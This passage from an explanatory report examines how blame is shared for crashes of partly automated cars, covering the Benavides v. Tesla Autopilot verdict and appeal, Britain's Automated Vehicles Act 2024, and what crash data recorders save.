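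Both statements come from the same calculation, and together they give a fairer picture than either alone. A regulator could specify which counterfactuals a company must report after a serious crash, including at least one about speed and one about the time the human had to respond. Lima and colleagues also want binding regulation, because they doubt that designers will volunteer explanations that count against themselves. They base their claim about blame mainly on philosophy and on studies of how people blame machines. To test it, researchers would have to show people the same crash with each explanation and compare whom they blamed.

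### Benavides v. Tesla

The main American test of shared blame arose from a crash on 25 April 2019 in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign, but the car went straight through at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, as they stood beside the SUV.

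*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the pre-trial evidence, much of which counts against McGee. He had pressed the accelerator, overriding Autopilot's 45 mph limit on that road. He agreed that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which gave him 11 seconds at 62 mph. He also knew it was his job to stop at stop signs.

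Other evidence counts against Tesla. The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the parked SUV, but it did not warn McGee about them or brake. Autopilot shut off about 1.65 seconds before impact, with a visual alert. The faster curve used earlier for urgent takeovers implies that about two in three drivers would not have begun to respond in that time, even if they had not been looking for a phone.

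Tesla also had a record of McGee's habits. In three months, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and resume using Autopilot. Tesla did not significantly restrict his use of it.

Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed claims about manufacturing defects and negligent misrepresentation but let those about design and warnings go ahead. She wrote that McGee's admission that he drove unsafely didn't make him solely responsible, particularly since he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025).

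In August 2025 the jury held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette Law School (2025). Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Insurance Journal (2026) describes the verdict as the first by a federal jury about a fatal crash involving Autopilot. McGee had already settled with the victims' side.

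The jury blamed the human more, as the experiments would predict, but still assigned the manufacturer substantial blame. The verdict suggests that jurors who hear weeks of evidence about a company's design may judge differently from people who read one paragraph, though one verdict can't refute a prediction about juries in general.

### The appeal

In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups argued for reversal in *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). Florida has two tests for a defective design: whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Both apply the standards of the time when the company made the product.

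The victims' side said the car should have had a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The business groups reply that these features were not standard in 2019 and that no car on sale would have prevented the crash. They add that braking for objects beside the road would cause false alarms and rear-end collisions, and that punishing Tesla for leaving features out would discourage companies from inventing new ones.

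False alarms are a serious concern, and Uber built in its one-second delay because of them. They are a weaker argument against blocking Autopilot on unsuitable roads. Tesla's manual said that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, and the car already applied a lower speed limit elsewhere, so it could detect which kind of road it was on. But experts for the victims conceded that such a block would not have stopped McGee from accelerating. The case for the block depends on whether he would have reached for his phone without Autopilot, which nobody can know for certain.

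Florida, Alabama and Georgia also filed a brief supporting Tesla. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the states want the court to at least cut the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. This would lower the total from about $243 million to $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August.

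Most such cases never reach a verdict. In September 2026, Tesla settled another lawsuit over a death involving Autopilot, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) that the car, a Model S on Autopilot, hit a fire engine at about 70 mph in 2023, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. The settlement's terms are confidential. A settlement can compensate a family sooner than a trial, but it leaves the public without a finding about who was at fault.

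### British and American law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle in advance who is answerable for a crash. The government authorises a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, must then answer for how the vehicle drives. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who can't be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives while the system is in control. The user remains responsible for other matters, such as insurance and being fit to take over.

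If the user ignores a proper takeover request, this protection ends only when the time allowed for responding has run out. A company therefore can't make the user criminally liable by sounding an alarm one second before impact. For vehicles with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator takes on duties such as dealing with breakdowns.

The regulator can fine the company, order changes or withdraw its authorisation. The company commits a crime if it gives false safety information or withholds relevant information, and the penalties are heavier if this leads to death or serious injury. This offence would be relevant to conduct like Cruise's incomplete reporting. Under an earlier law from 2018, the vehicle's insurer compensates the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

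Most of this is not yet in operation. In June 2025, the government announced that it would permit pilot schemes for driverless passenger services from spring 2026 and aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, drivers of private cars in Britain can't rely on the protection in 2026. Detailed rules, including the safety principles that vehicles must meet, have to come first.

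The United States has no equivalent national law on who is liable. State courts and juries divide responsibility after harm occurs, using rules about negligence and defective products. The table compares the two approaches.

| Issue | Britain, once the Act is fully in force | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Crash while a self-driving system is in control | Company answers to the regulator, user can't be prosecuted for the driving | Depends on the state and the facts |
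| Crash just after a takeover request | User protected until the time allowed runs out | Jury may weigh how much time the driver had |
| Compensation | Insurer pays first | Victim usually has to settle or prove fault or a defect |
| Crash with a Level 2 system | Driver responsible as usual, maker may also be liable | Driver and maker may share liability |

The British approach gives victims and users an answer sooner. Benavides Leon's family waited more than six years for a verdict and were still facing an appeal in 2026. But the American trial exposed internal evidence about Tesla's design that might never have come out if an insurer had paid the claim. Punitive damages can also deter a company that would treat ordinary compensation as a cost of business.

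The Act would not have protected McGee, because Autopilot is a Level 2 system, which would not qualify as self-driving. The Act's clear distinction between driver and user therefore helps least with the cars in which people and machines most often share control. A driver who wrongly believes the car is self-driving would still be liable, so the Act also restricts marketing that could cause this mistake.

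### What crash recorders save

None of these systems works well without a record of what happened. The event data recorder found in most modern cars saves basic measurements around a crash, such as speed, braking and how hard the driver pressed the accelerator. American recorders have typically covered the five seconds before a crash, although NHTSA adopted a rule in December 2024 that lengthens this to 20 seconds for later models. A five-second recording would have missed more than half of the 11 seconds in which McGee could have seen the junction.

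Cars approved under UN Regulation No. 157 need a second recorder for the automated system. Among other events, it logs when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, or begins an emergency manoeuvre. The log can show whether the driver or the system was in control, and how long the driver had to respond.

Manufacturers may collect much more data. According to Electrek (2025), McGee's car combined video and other data into a single file, sent it to Tesla within about three minutes of the crash and deleted its own copy. In an April order, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) described how Tesla indexes such files by the car's Autopilot computer and by trip, so it can find the data from a particular crash.

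Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it did not have the file. An expert they hired then recovered evidence of the file from the car's computer. Electrek calls Tesla's conduct deception, but The Spokesman-Review reported that Judge Bloom did not find enough evidence that the failure to produce the data was intentional. She did order Tesla to pay the costs that failure had caused. Whatever the motive, the episode shows the risk of leaving the only complete copy with the company under investigation.

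Even a complete recording of what a system did may not show why it did it. The data in Benavides showed when Autopilot shut off, to a hundredth of a second, but not why. They also showed that the car had detected the SUV, which made it harder to understand why it didn't warn McGee. In Tempe, investigators could follow each change in how the software classified Herzberg, but to explain why it waited to brake, they had to find out how Uber's engineers had designed it.

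A useful record of an urgent moral decision would include the paths, risks and weights needed to explain the planner's choice. This need not take much storage. A planner that compares 100 paths ten times a second, with ten numbers for each path, produces 200,000 numbers in 20 seconds. At four bytes each, they take up 0.8 megabytes, less than many phone photographs.

The record should also identify the version of the rules in force and the person who approved it. In the opening case, investigators could then find out that the car stayed in its lane because of the cyclist, and ask that person why the company had allowed the car to pass a row of parked vehicles at 50 km/h.
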